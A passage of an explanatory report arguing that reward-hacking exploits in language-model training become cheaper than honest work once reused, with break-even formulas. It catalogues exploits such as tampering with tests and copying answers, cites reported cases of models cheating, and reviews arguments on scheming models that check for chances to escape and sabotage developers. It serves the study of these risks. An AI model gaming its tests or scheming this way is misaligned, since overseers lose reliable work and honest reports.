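# Amortized exploit discovery: why comparing the cost of cheating and honest work one episode at a time misleads

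## Episodes, rewards and exploits

Amortized exploit discovery is the spreading of the effort of finding a way to cheat at a task over every later use of the same cheat. It can occur in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which a system attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Systems trained this way sometimes earn a high score without doing the work. Over thousands of attempts, cheating can take less total effort than honest work, even if the cheat is harder to find than the task is to do once, because the system can use one discovery in many attempts. People often argue that cheating should be rare because a way to cheat is usually harder to find than the task is to do, but this compares the effort within a single attempt.

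### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is first trained to predict text using a very large body of writing. Developers then train it to imitate worked examples, and usually turn to reinforcement learning only after that. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook built around failed training runs, describes how this last stage works. The model makes several complete attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and an update makes the moves that led to good scores more probable and the moves that led to bad scores less probable. Because nobody shows the model how to reach the answer, it can find methods that no worked example contained, which is both the appeal of the technique and one of its hazards.

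In one example of a coding task, a small program calculates postage but charges the wrong price for parcels over twenty kilograms. The model receives a copy of the program's files, a customer's complaint, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Once the model stops, a grading program runs twelve tests on the result. Two of them failed before the model began. The reward is 1 if all twelve pass and 0 otherwise.

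Real training tasks are much like this. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually make them from public software projects. They pick a bug that the project's programmers fixed, restore the code from before the fix, and grade the model with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from its start to the reward. Each episode of the postage task starts from a fresh copy of the files, so the model's edits don't carry over to the next attempt. The *environment* is the task, the available tools and files, and the program that computes the reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, note that the terminology is not fully standardized and that the boundary between "environment" and "task" is somewhat fuzzy.

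The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. After reading the complaint, the model might have a 40 per cent chance of running the tests next, a 30 per cent chance of opening the file that holds the prices, and a one in a thousand chance of doing something odd. Two attempts by the same policy can therefore go differently, and training depends on these differences.

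In the notation of *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such tasks automatically, the policy π answers a question Q with a group of attempts a₁ to a_G. A checking program V gives each attempt a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts with a reward of 1 more likely. If every attempt in the group gets the same reward, a method that works by comparing attempts has no difference to learn from. For this reason, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. The same condition applies to cheating, since a trick that doesn't appear in any attempt is never rewarded.

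A plain pass-or-fail reward does not depend on effort. A fix that took ten steps and one that took two hundred both earn 1, unless the developer adds a penalty for length. Effort still matters indirectly, because an attempt has limited length and a long search will often reach that limit before finding anything.

### Honest solutions and exploits

The honest solution to the postage task is to find the faulty line and correct it. The customer wants a program that charges the right price, and the twelve tests only stand in for that. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives this as a standard case of a proxy, a measure that developers use in place of the thing they care about. A model could leave the faulty line alone and interfere with the tests so that they pass whatever price the program computes. It would then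 get a reward of 1 even though the program still charged the wrong amount for heavy parcels.

*Reward hacking* means earning reward without doing what the task was meant to require, and an *exploit* is a specific method of reward hacking that works in one or more environments. Interfering with the tests is one kind among several. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts exploits into six groups by what they do:

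- taking the answer from material that lies near the task but is no part of it
- altering the code that does the measuring
- faking intermediate results so as to skip required steps
- satisfying a shallow check of the output's form
- tailoring the work to the particular checks that are visible
- disrupting the grading so that an unfavourable score never arrives

A well-known example of the first group occurs in software tasks. If a developer carelessly reverts a project's code to an earlier version, the stored history may still contain the official fix, and Gui found that models search for it.

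Whether something counts as reward hacking depends on what the people who set the task intended. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly holds that when a model cheats in an evaluation, a solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose is a problem for the measurement whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood what the evaluator expected. People also use the term for cheating in tests of finished models, where no reward is at stake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that it uses the term this way because it treats cheating on its tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward.

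In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average total reward under the proxy and the true reward. They proved that when every policy that assigns probabilities to actions is allowed, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank policies identically or one of them is constant.

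In the postage task, policy π might correct the price in six attempts out of ten, while policy π′ interferes with the tests in nine attempts out of ten and never corrects the price. π′ would score higher on the tests even though the customer would prefer π. Almost any practical proxy allows such a pair, so the useful question about an environment is how likely training is to produce a policy like π′. That depends on how hard the exploit is to find and use.

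Once an attempt finds an exploit, training reinforces it, in Gui's words, "just as it would reinforce a real solution". Suppose that of eight attempts at the postage task, six fail, one corrects the faulty line and one interferes with the tests. The last two both receive a reward of 1, regardless of how they got the tests to pass, so the update makes both behaviours more probable.

### What carries over from one episode to the next

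Some exploits are easy to explain because they take less work than the honest solution from the start. In a case that Thaman describes, the task was to pick out certain records from a large service log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 model finished in two calls by copying from a file of precomputed answers it found beside the task.

Other exploits take real searching. Suppose that correcting the postage program takes thirty steps, and finding a way to interfere with its tests takes three hundred. Why would training ever favour the exploit? Difficulty does hold cheating back. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) hypothesizes that a model will cheat when the loophole is easier to explore than the task, and in an experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models cheated less as the exploit became harder to find.

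Whether cheating takes less effort than honest work depends on whether anything carries over from one episode to the next. If nothing does, the model has to search for an exploit again in every episode, and the honest fix remains less work. Otherwise, the model can search once and afterwards only has to use the exploit it found.

A discovered exploit can carry over to later episodes through the model's weights, an agent's memory or shared files, training data, or an environment that developers reuse for a later model.

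The weights are the numbers inside the model, billions of them in a large one, that determine the policy. Each update changes them, and the next episodes run on the changed version. Suppose one in ten thousand attempts at the postage task finds the interference. At the next attempt the files are fresh and the model doesn't remember the last one, but the update has made the same moves slightly more probable. Another success makes them more probable again, and with enough rewarded episodes the long search shrinks to a few steps. Discovery is therefore usually gradual, with the weights storing it over many updates. Rewards also make the honest fix more probable, so the exploit has to compete with it. The model carries its weights into every other environment it trains in, though an exploit that works on the postage tests may be useless there.

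An agent's memory can carry an exploit into later episodes faster than training can, and without changing the model's weights. An agent is a language model together with the program that lets it act, and many agents can write notes or files that they, or other agents, read in later episodes. An agent that reads a note on how to get past the tests doesn't have to search for a way itself. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) had coding agents record their submissions and test results in a shared memory, and some of the agents adopted an exploit that another had recorded there.

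Training data can carry an exploit from one model to another. According to Barber and Denain, developers reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as worked examples for a model to imitate. If the only filter is whether the tests passed, an attempt that interfered with the tests gets through, and a model that imitates it doesn't have to find the exploit by searching. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless verbal habit that spread between the company's models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to such talk while training a "Nerdy" personality, and Rogero relates that the resulting outputs were then used to fine-tune new models. An exploit could spread in the same way.

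If the postage tests have a weakness that nobody fixes, the next model trained on them has to discover the exploit again, unless its weights or data already contain it. It can then use the exploit for the rest of its training run. Cost gives developers a reason to reuse environments. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single task, and founders of two companies that build environments told them that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Under a shared licence, several companies can end up training models with the same faulty grader.

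This kind of bookkeeping is called *amortized*. To amortize a cost is to spread a single payment over many uses. A publisher, for example, pays once to typeset a book, which adds a lot to the cost of each copy in a print run of ten but very little in a run of ten thousand. Machine learning researchers already use the term. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) applies it to using a lot of computation to train a network once and then benefiting each time the network is used. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model that gives a short correct answer straight away because it did the laborious working-out during training.

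The search for an exploit can be counted in the same way. In the postage task, it took three hundred steps. If the exploit then takes three steps to use and works in a hundred episodes, each episode's share of the search is three steps and its total is six, compared with thirty for the honest fix. If a developer corrects the tests after five episodes, each episode's share is sixty steps, and honest work would have taken fewer steps overall. The break-even point is somewhere between five and a hundred episodes.

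## Arguments that honest work costs less than cheating

In the postage task, the exploit takes less total effort than the honest fix only if the model uses it often enough. Three common arguments for expecting honest work leave out the number of uses. The first is that an exploit is harder to find than the task is to do. The second concerns *scheming*, in which a model does well in training only as a means to some later goal of its own. A schemer has to think about its plans as well as its work, so it should lose out to a model that just works. The third is that a cheat has to keep its story consistent, while an honest worker can simply report what happened.

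### The difficulty of finding an exploit

Some exploits are so far from anything a system would ordinarily try that training never reaches them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (Millidge, 2026) gives the example of a program that plays the board game Go. The program could in theory win by hacking the computer it runs on, but this is so distant from ordinary play that it may be effectively unreachable. Monitors and better graders add to the distance, raising what Millidge calls the "activation energy" of finding a way to cheat.

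Millidge expects this protection to weaken. The behaviour developers want is only "metastable", like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside. Cheating would earn more reward, and the model stays honest only until training finds a way to cheat. Longer and more complex tasks add more ways to cheat, and more computation lets training explore more of them.

Fabien Roger, in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025), makes the narrower prediction that a model learns no faster by working out how its training operates than by ordinary practice "when the model doesn't already know the facts it needs to exploit". Current models don't know how a grader will score them and would have trouble guessing, so he thinks it is more efficient for training to instil the right kind of effort directly. He also proposes a test in which developers tell a model, while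 it learns from worked examples, to think about the process that produced the examples and to answer as that process would. He gives a 90 per cent probability that this instruction would not help the model learn from fewer examples.

The condition in that prediction no longer holds once an exploit is in the weights or in a shared file, because the model then has the facts it needs. The difficulty of finding those facts no longer protects the task, and may only delay cheating. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, models took longer to learn more complicated loopholes but reached nearly the maximum reward in every version of the experiment.

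The argument also depends on the task being fairly easy. Thaman made tasks harder without changing the available exploits, which raised the median for a successful honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of the harder ones. In the extreme case, a task has no honest solution. Millidge attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly to such a task, in which OpenAI's agents lacked necessary files and could earn the reward only by cheating.

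### The extra reasoning of a deceptive model

The argument about extra reasoning goes back at least to Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018). Christiano imagined searching for the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves some prediction problem. The search might turn up what he called a daemon, a program with its own goals that predicts well only because doing so serves them. He suspected that a daemon could never be the smallest solution, because a smaller circuit could predict just as well without the daemon's reasoning about its goals. If the daemon reasons about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a circuit with that answer built in needs fewer gates. Christiano left the question open and doubted that it mattered much in itself, since real training methods are strongly biased toward simple programs.

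*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* turns this intuition into the conjecture that, if a set of tasks doesn't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance on them is not deceptive. The premise is that planning to deceive is "one step removed from planning how to accomplish the intended goal". The post compares an employee who simply wants to do what the boss asked with one who also wonders why the boss asked, and who may end up planning to take the boss's job.

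Yonadav Shavit, in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), compares three kinds of program that training might produce:

- An honest program stores a good approximation of what training rewards and pursues it.
- A slow deceptive program stores only a simple goal of its own. In every episode it has to work out again that it needs to pass training, and what the current task rewards.
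- A fast deceptive program stores its own goal, the approximation of what training rewards, and a test for whether developers have released it into the world. Until the test comes out positive, it behaves like the honest program.

In simplified notation, suppose that training favours the program with the lowest L + λT, where L is program length, T is running time, and λ is the weight training puts on time. The slow deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but takes longer to run, so it loses if λ is large enough. The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one because it carries an extra test, but Shavit notes that both differences are small. A deceptive program can therefore avoid nearly all of the time penalty by storing its conclusion instead of repeating the same reasoning in every episode.

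Shavit accepts that memory undermines the argument. If a model has memory that lasts from one episode to the next, its whole training is in effect one long episode, and the cost of a thought is "amortized over all other episodes". He recommends that developers avoid giving models such memory.

In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese assumes that deceptive programs spend computation "on tasks that don't contribute to good performance", and he defines misbehaviour to exclude anything that does contribute to it. The argument therefore applies to a model that spends effort on private plans, but not to one that interferes with the postage tests, because that exploit is what earns the reward.

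### Carlsmith's speed arguments

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training, divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three kinds:

- **Deciding to do well in training.** The model reasons backwards from what it wants later to the conclusion that it should score well now.
- **Checking for opportunities.** The model has to notice when it could escape or take over, even though its developers may set traps with fake opportunities.
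- **Undermining its developers early.** The model might put hidden weaknesses into code or do deliberately poor research, and it has to avoid getting caught. This is optional.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that the decision takes little thought. Checking whether it is safe to act could take much more under close supervision, and he compares it to judging when to commit a crime in a surveillance state whose police keep setting traps. A schemer that is too cautious gives its developers time to improve their methods, while one that puts too much thought into checking does worse at its tasks, which training penalizes. Undermining the developers is harder still, because a saboteur can't act exactly like a loyal colleague, as a spy who only pretends to be loyal can.

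Scheming also allows a model's goal to be simpler, which training may favour. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to do well in training, so a schemer can have whichever is simplest to represent. To compare this advantage with the extra computation scheming requires, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If it needs at least ten steps to decide to do well, and doesn't start on the task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He then assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler goal would save no more than 0.0001 per cent of them.

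The first percentage is a thousand times the second, and Carlsmith concludes that the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of its simpler goal. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". One percentage is a share of computation and the other a share of parameters, so the conclusion depends on how much weight training gives to saving each. Carlsmith says it would be strange, without some further argument, for training to give so much more weight to parameters.

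Both effects are small and matter only if training selects strongly enough to respond to them. Carlsmith uses the word *slack* for how loosely training selects. With a lot of slack, a difference of 0.1 per cent could easily matter less than how much room the model has for written reasoning or when the developer stops training. The pass-or-fail reward in the postage task leaves this kind of slack because it does not depend on effort. Developers can reduce slack by giving models less time or computation, though this may also make them less capable.

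Carlsmith adds a more speculative argument about motivation. Suppose two equally clever people stack bricks for a million years, one for a distant payment and the other out of love for the work. He would bet on the one who loves it, whose tastes and habits suit the work. A model that cares directly about its task might outperform one that does the task as a means to something else, but Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this.

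### Storing the decision

Carlsmith's estimate has the model repeat the ten steps on every input, but he points out that it may not have to. In a footnote, he writes that a model could more easily "cache" (store for later use) the conclusion that it should do well in training, while it might have to repeat the check for opportunities. He is also unsure how the estimate applies to a model that can remember its decision instead of making it again each time, or to one that can do this reasoning in parallel with its work on the task.

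Storing the conclusion takes up space in the weights or in memory, which reduces the advantage of having a simple goal. Carlsmith also suggests that training might fix the stored conclusion in place and remove the goals that led to it. The model would then do well in training without any ulterior motive, and would no longer be a schemer. By contrast, a model that has learned to interfere with the postage tests still does so, and still gets the reward, even if training removes every trace of the original search.

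*A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* addresses a similar question through a debate between two fictional characters. Skeptic puts the chance of this kind of deception at under 1 per cent, partly because a model would have to repeat the reasoning "over and over again", each time within a single pass through the network. Advocate, who puts the chance at 40 per cent, replies that a model will probably have developed the circuits for such reasoning before the later stages of training, so using them will barely affect its performance. On this view, even a deceptive model that stores nothing might lose very little performance.

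### Reasoning models

Carlsmith's example is a network that answers after a single pass. Newer reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which leaves much more room for thoughts unrelated to the task. Roger guesses that the extra time scheming takes doesn't matter for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Suppose such a model began training with a short passage of scheming at the start of its reasoning. He predicts, with 75 per cent probability, that a similar amount of reinforcement learning to R1-Zero's would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty for length. His reasons are that long reasoning has room for the passage and that the training method explores poorly, so the model may seldom try leaving it out.

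Roger still became less worried about scheming, for reasons mostly unrelated to its cost. He lowered his estimate of the chance that the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold would scheme, from about 25 to about 15 per cent. Reasoning models learn most of what they know from human writing, so he thinks their intermediate reasoning is mostly human-like and benign. The same weights produce a model's short answers and its long reasoning, so good behaviour in one should tend to carry over to the other. He also argues that reinforcement learning mostly teaches skills for particular kinds of problem, so it has few opportunities to teach scheming. These arguments don't rule out reward hacking, which Roger notes reasoning models sometimes do.

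In the comments, a researcher who had studied an OpenAI model disputed part of this, saying that the model reasoned explicitly and at length about what would earn reward. Reasoning this way across many environments, and acting on it, is called *reward-seeking*. Roger replied that the prompts in those environments pointed towards such behaviour, and he limited his claim to regular training environments. The researcher answered that some of the tests had given the model no role or goal.

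### Keeping a story consistent

Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), proposed training AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. They hoped the honest side would have an advantage. In one example, only the debaters can see a picture of a cat, and the liar says it shows a dog. The honest debater points out the cat's green eye, so the liar has to explain the green patch as a blade of grass. The honest debater then asks why there is no green above or below it. When people at OpenAI played this game, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because "it's cognitively difficult to construct a detailed lie".

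Amodei and Irving also tested a simpler, automated version, in which a program acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the games.

Carlsmith makes the same argument more generally. An innocent murder suspect can just recall what happened that night, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. This extra work matters most when time is short and someone is looking for inconsistencies. Carlsmith adds that people often deceive each other successfully, and that an adult may find it easy to beat children at a game of deception.

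Later research on debate also weakened the argument. *Debate update* describes obfuscated dishonest arguments that the researchers saw no way to distinguish from honest ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning before answering made language models more likely to choose honesty in dilemmas where honesty had a stated downside, such as losing a raise. If models needed to think in order to deceive, more time to think might be expected to make deception more common instead. However, the experiment measures which option a model prefers and gives little evidence about how much work it takes to maintain a lie.

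A model that cheats needs a cover story only if someone asks it to explain its work. The twelve tests in the postage task don't require an explanation from a model that interferes with them. If a monitor also reads the model's work, the model may need an explanation that fits each new task.

### Which costs recur

The *discovery cost* of an exploit is the effort a system needs to find it for the first time. Its *running cost* is the effort needed to use it in one more episode, and the *honest cost* is the effort needed to do the task as intended in one episode. The costs of scheming can also be divided into one-time and recurring costs.

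| Cost | Can a system pay it once? | What recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an exploit | Yes, if the exploit carries over and still works | Using the exploit |
| Deciding to do well in training | Yes, if the model stores the conclusion | Recalling the conclusion |
| Checking for a chance to escape or take over | Mostly not, because circumstances change | The check |
| Undermining developers unnoticed | Only in part, because a method may work again | The act and its concealment |
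| Keeping a story consistent | Only if the same story fits later episodes | Answers to new questions |

The argument that cheating is harder than honest work assumes that every episode requires the effort of discovering an exploit. That assumption is false while a discovered exploit keeps working and can be reused. Cheating can still take more effort overall if using the exploit takes as much effort as doing the task.

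The argument from extra reasoning works only if a model has to repeat that reasoning and training is strict enough to penalize it. A model that reuses its decision to do well in training doesn't have to repeat the reasoning behind that decision, but it still has to repeat the reasoning for checking and for undermining developers. The argument from consistency depends on someone continuing to ask new questions, and reuse does little to weaken that premise.

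Reuse also helps a schemer less than it helps a reward hacker. A schemer that behaves well in training still has to do the task, so even if it stores every conclusion it can, it needs at least as much computation as an honest model that does the task the same way. A reward hacker uses an exploit instead of doing the task, so once it has found the exploit, it can need far less computation per episode than an honest model.

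## The cost of an exploit that is found once and used many times

In the postage task, finding the exploit takes three hundred steps, and using it takes three steps each time. The honest fix takes thirty steps each time, so cheating takes fewer total steps than honest work from the twelfth use onward. This report's formulas for the comparison don't come from a published model.

### The break-even count

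Let F be the discovery cost, e the running cost and h the honest cost, all in the same unit, such as steps, minutes or dollars. If a system finds an exploit and uses it in only one episode, the total cost is F + e, compared with h for honest work. If F is much larger than h, honest work costs less, and people who argue that cheating is too hard to be worthwhile are right about that one episode.

Now suppose the exploit works in N episodes before it stops working. N is the *reuse count*. The system pays F once and e every time, so cheating costs F + Ne in total, and doing the same episodes honestly costs Nh. Dividing both totals by N gives the cost per episode, which is F/N + e for cheating and h for honest work. Cheating is therefore cheaper when

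F/N + e < h, or equivalently N > F/(h − e).

Each use of the exploit saves h − e, so it takes F/(h − e) uses to save F. This number is the *break-even count*. The formula applies only when e is below h, because otherwise there is no saving.

In the postage task each use saves 27 steps, and 300/27 is about 11.1, so cheating takes fewer steps in total from the twelfth use onwards. If F = 1,000, h = 10 and e = 1, each use saves 9 steps, and 1,000/9 is about 111.1, so cheating takes fewer steps in total from the 112th use onwards.

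| Uses (N) | Total cost of cheating | Total cost of honest work | Cost of cheating per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 10 | 1,001 |
| 111 | 1,111 | 1,110 | 10.01 |
| 112 | 1,112 | 1,120 | 9.93 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 |

In the first episode, cheating takes a hundred times as much effort as honest work. Cheating takes less total effort from the 112th use onward, and over 10,000 episodes it takes about a ninth as much. When reusing the exploit takes little effort, the break-even count is close to F/h, the same ratio that makes cheating look impractical in one episode. An exploit that is a hundred times harder to find than the task is to do needs roughly a hundred uses to break even, and one that is a million times harder needs roughly a million.

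F has to include the attempts that found nothing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a search in which an Anthropic model made a thousand separate attempts to find security flaws in an operating system. The attempt that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they write that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would succeed. The whole search cost just under $20,000, but it also produced several dozen other findings, so not all of that should be counted as the cost of finding one flaw.

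Honest work can also have a one-time cost, G, because a model may need a lot of training before it can do a task at all. The break-even count is then (F − G)/(h − e). With G = 400 in the example above, cheating has the lower total cost from the 67th use. An honest skill may also be useful in more environments than an exploit, which would spread G over more episodes than F.

All of this assumes that every attempt succeeds. If the honest method earns the reward only half the time, each honest reward costs 20 instead of 10, and an exploit that always works breaks even at the 53rd reward. The break-even count is therefore lower on harder tasks, which fits Thaman's finding that two models with no record of cheating on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. If a task has no honest solution, the exploit breaks even at the first reward.

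Training won't necessarily produce cheating just because cheating takes less total effort than honest work, since a pass-or-fail reward ignores effort. Effort matters mainly because a three-step exploit fits into almost any attempt, while a long honest solution may not fit.

### Patches, penalties and new environments

Developers can stop an exploit by changing the environment. Let p be the chance that they patch it after each use. The exploit gets a first use for certain, a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of uses:

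1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

On average, cheating then costs F + e/p, and doing the same episodes honestly costs h/p. Multiplying both by p shows that cheating is cheaper on average when

pF + e < h.

With F = 1,000, h = 10 and e = 1, this requires p to be below 0.009, or fewer than about one patch in every 111 uses. If p is 0.01, cheating costs 11 per episode on average, which is more than honest work. If p is 0.005, cheating costs 6.

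Individual results vary widely around these averages. At p = 0.005 the exploit lasts 200 uses on average, but there is a 43 per cent chance that a patch arrives before the 112th use. A system that searched for only one exploit would quite often make a net loss, even though a large number of such searches would produce a net gain overall.

When an exploit gets patched may also depend more on how much time has passed than on how many times it has been used. Suppose developers take a week to notice an exploit. If they run a thousand episodes a day, it is used 7,000 times in that week, but if they run one a day, it is used only seven times. Noticing exploits within a week therefore protects a fast training run much less than a slow one.

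Penalties enter the formula differently. Let q be the chance that someone catches the system in any one use, and L the cost of the penalty, converted into the same unit as the other costs. Cheating is then cheaper on average when

pF + e + qL < h.

With p = 0.002, the first two terms come to 3, which leaves a margin of 7. A penalty of 700 imposed once in a hundred uses averages 7 per use, which uses up the whole margin. Spreading F over more uses lowers its share per use but doesn't reduce qL, because every use carries the risk of a penalty. Hiding the exploit also takes effort on every use, so that effort belongs in e.

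Developers will often patch an exploit when they catch a system using it. If they patch after every catch and never otherwise, then q equals p and the condition becomes p(F + L) + e < h. In the example, a penalty of 1,000 halves the patch rate below which this condition holds, from 0.009 to 0.0045.

An exploit may also need changes before it works in a new environment. The cost of adapting it to one environment is the porting cost, c. If the system can then use the exploit n times there, porting is worthwhile when c + ne < nh, or n > c/(h − e). This is the original formula with c in place of F, so each environment has its own small break-even count. With c = 60, the exploit must be used at least seven times in an environment for porting to be worthwhile.

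The savings that remain after porting still have to offset the discovery cost, F. Suppose F is 1,000 and each environment allows ten uses of the exploit, which together save 90. Porting the exploit to each environment costs 60, so the net saving is 30, and the system needs 34 environments to offset F. With no porting cost, it would need 12.

### When reuse never makes cheating cheaper

More uses reduce only the share of F that each episode carries. Honest work stays cheaper at any reuse count if the costs that recur are at least as large as h, which can happen in several ways:

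- Using the exploit takes as much effort as doing the task (e ≥ h). To fake the results of a long analysis convincingly, for example, a system might have to do most of the analysis.
- The exploit is easy to use, but the expected penalty makes up the difference (e + qL ≥ h).
- Each environment needs its own version of the exploit, and porting costs at least as much as the uses there save (c ≥ n(h − e)). In the extreme case nothing transfers, and c is as large as F.

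A patch works by limiting N, but a system could look for a new exploit after every patch. If each search costs F again, cheating costs pF + e per episode in the long run, and honest work costs less over any number of episodes if h is below that sum.

The cost of honest work, h, can also change. If training improves the model at the task enough that h falls from 10 to 2, while F and e stay the same, the break-even count in the example rises from about 111 to 1,000. If h falls to 1, the exploit no longer saves anything. Teaching a model to do its work well therefore gives some protection against cheating, but only on tasks where h can fall close to e.

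### Who pays the discovery cost

The formulas add up costs regardless of who bears them. An exploit can be reused even if no system chose to search at length in order to save effort later. A system that planned this way would need to care about future episodes and expect the exploit to last.

In reinforcement learning, a model can find an exploit by chance. Suppose that one in ten thousand attempts at the postage task happens on the way to interfere with the tests, and that each attempt takes thirty steps. On average, the model takes 300,000 steps to find the exploit. If all of those steps count toward the discovery cost, the exploit breaks even only after about 11,000 uses. But the developer was going to run those attempts anyway, to train the model to fix postage programs, so finding the exploit adds almost no steps. Training can then make the exploit more common, even though nobody decided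 to look for it.

An agent can also use an exploit that another agent discovered. If one agent takes three hundred steps to find the exploit and records it in a shared file, every agent that reads the file can use it in three steps, plus the effort of reading. N is then the number of uses by all the agents together. Ten agents that each use the postage exploit twice would together pass its break-even count, though none would alone. An earlier model can also make the discovery, if developers use its successful attempts as worked examples for the next model. So can people, if they publish a description of an exploit that later ends up in a model's training data.

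Many systems may have no reason to care about later episodes. An agent that wants only the reward in its current episode would not search for an exploit when F + e is greater than h. But once the exploit is in the agent's weights, or in a file it can read, F is in the past, so the agent would compare only e with h and choose the exploit whenever e is smaller. Indifference to later episodes could even make cheating more likely, because the agent would ignore any penalty that falls after the episode ends.

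The objection still holds where only a deliberate search would find the exploit, as in Millidge's example of hacking the computer in a game of Go. An agent that cares only about the present game will never do that search, no matter how many games it could win by cheating, so it won't have the exploit unless another agent, model or person supplies it.

### Mass attackers and the cost of new exploits

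People who attack software face the same kind of costs, and researchers have measured some of them. In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Developing an exploit takes skill and time, but an attacker can then use it against many computers.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, propose that attackers avoid developing new exploits while their existing ones still bring in enough. Standard security advice assumes instead that attackers will eventually use every serious vulnerability they can. The authors confine their theory to mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, and exclude specialized groups that pick a few valuable targets.

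In their model, an attacker pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit and a small continuing cost to keep it working. These correspond to F and e. The number of computers still open to the exploit shrinks as their owners install patches, in proportion to exp(−λt), where t is time and λ is the patching rate, so λ plays the part of p. The attacker's income shrinks with it, and at some point a new exploit becomes worth its fixed cost. With F for the cost of the new exploit, the best time to introduce it is

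T* = (1/δ) ln[F/r − δΔ/(λ + δ)],

where r is the income from each computer, Δ is the number of additional computers the new exploit would reach, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The formula applies when F is large enough compared with the expected income. A higher development cost delays the new exploit, and a larger supply of fresh targets brings it forward. Using discount rates from economics, Allodi and colleagues put the minimum wait at roughly 100 to 400 days.

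They tested the model on the security company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, with up to three years of history for each. They paired successive attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second attack used the same vulnerability as the first. This gave about 2.3 million observations. Second attacks should mostly reuse the same vulnerability if attackers avoid work, but should often target a different one in the same version of a program if attackers use whatever is available.

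Repeats were the most common kind of pair in every category of software. About 20 per cent of pairs used the same exploit even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one only after around 800 days. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, estimated that an exploit lasts two years before attackers replace it. It also found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on how much time had passed or whether the vulnerability was known. Attackers seem to get a new exploit when updates stop the old one from working. A system in the accounting above would behave the same way if it searched again only after a patch.

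One pair of vulnerabilities in the web browser Internet Explorer 7 seemed to contradict the theory, because attackers used both against the same version. Allodi and colleagues examined the published code and found that the second exploit was little more than the first rearranged, with its variables renamed. The porting cost was therefore close to zero, and attackers did port the exploit.

Most mass attackers don't develop their own exploits. They usually take them from a shared pool, often by buying or renting them on underground markets. The developer recovers the cost of discovery from many customers, so an attacker can use an exploit that would not have been worth developing for a single campaign.

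The evidence for work-aversion has limits. The regression explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked, and the data can't link attacks to individual attackers or show what they earned. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of exploit writers could produce a similar pattern, though they think the number of competing sellers counts against this. Inefficient supply chains are another possible explanation. The records also come from one security company and end by 2013, so they describe attackers who had no help from modern AI.

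### The lifetime of secret exploits

Mass attackers mostly use vulnerabilities that are already public. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the public, including the software's maker, doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists for it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private research group, which they call Busby and treat as a stand-in for a government's own hackers.

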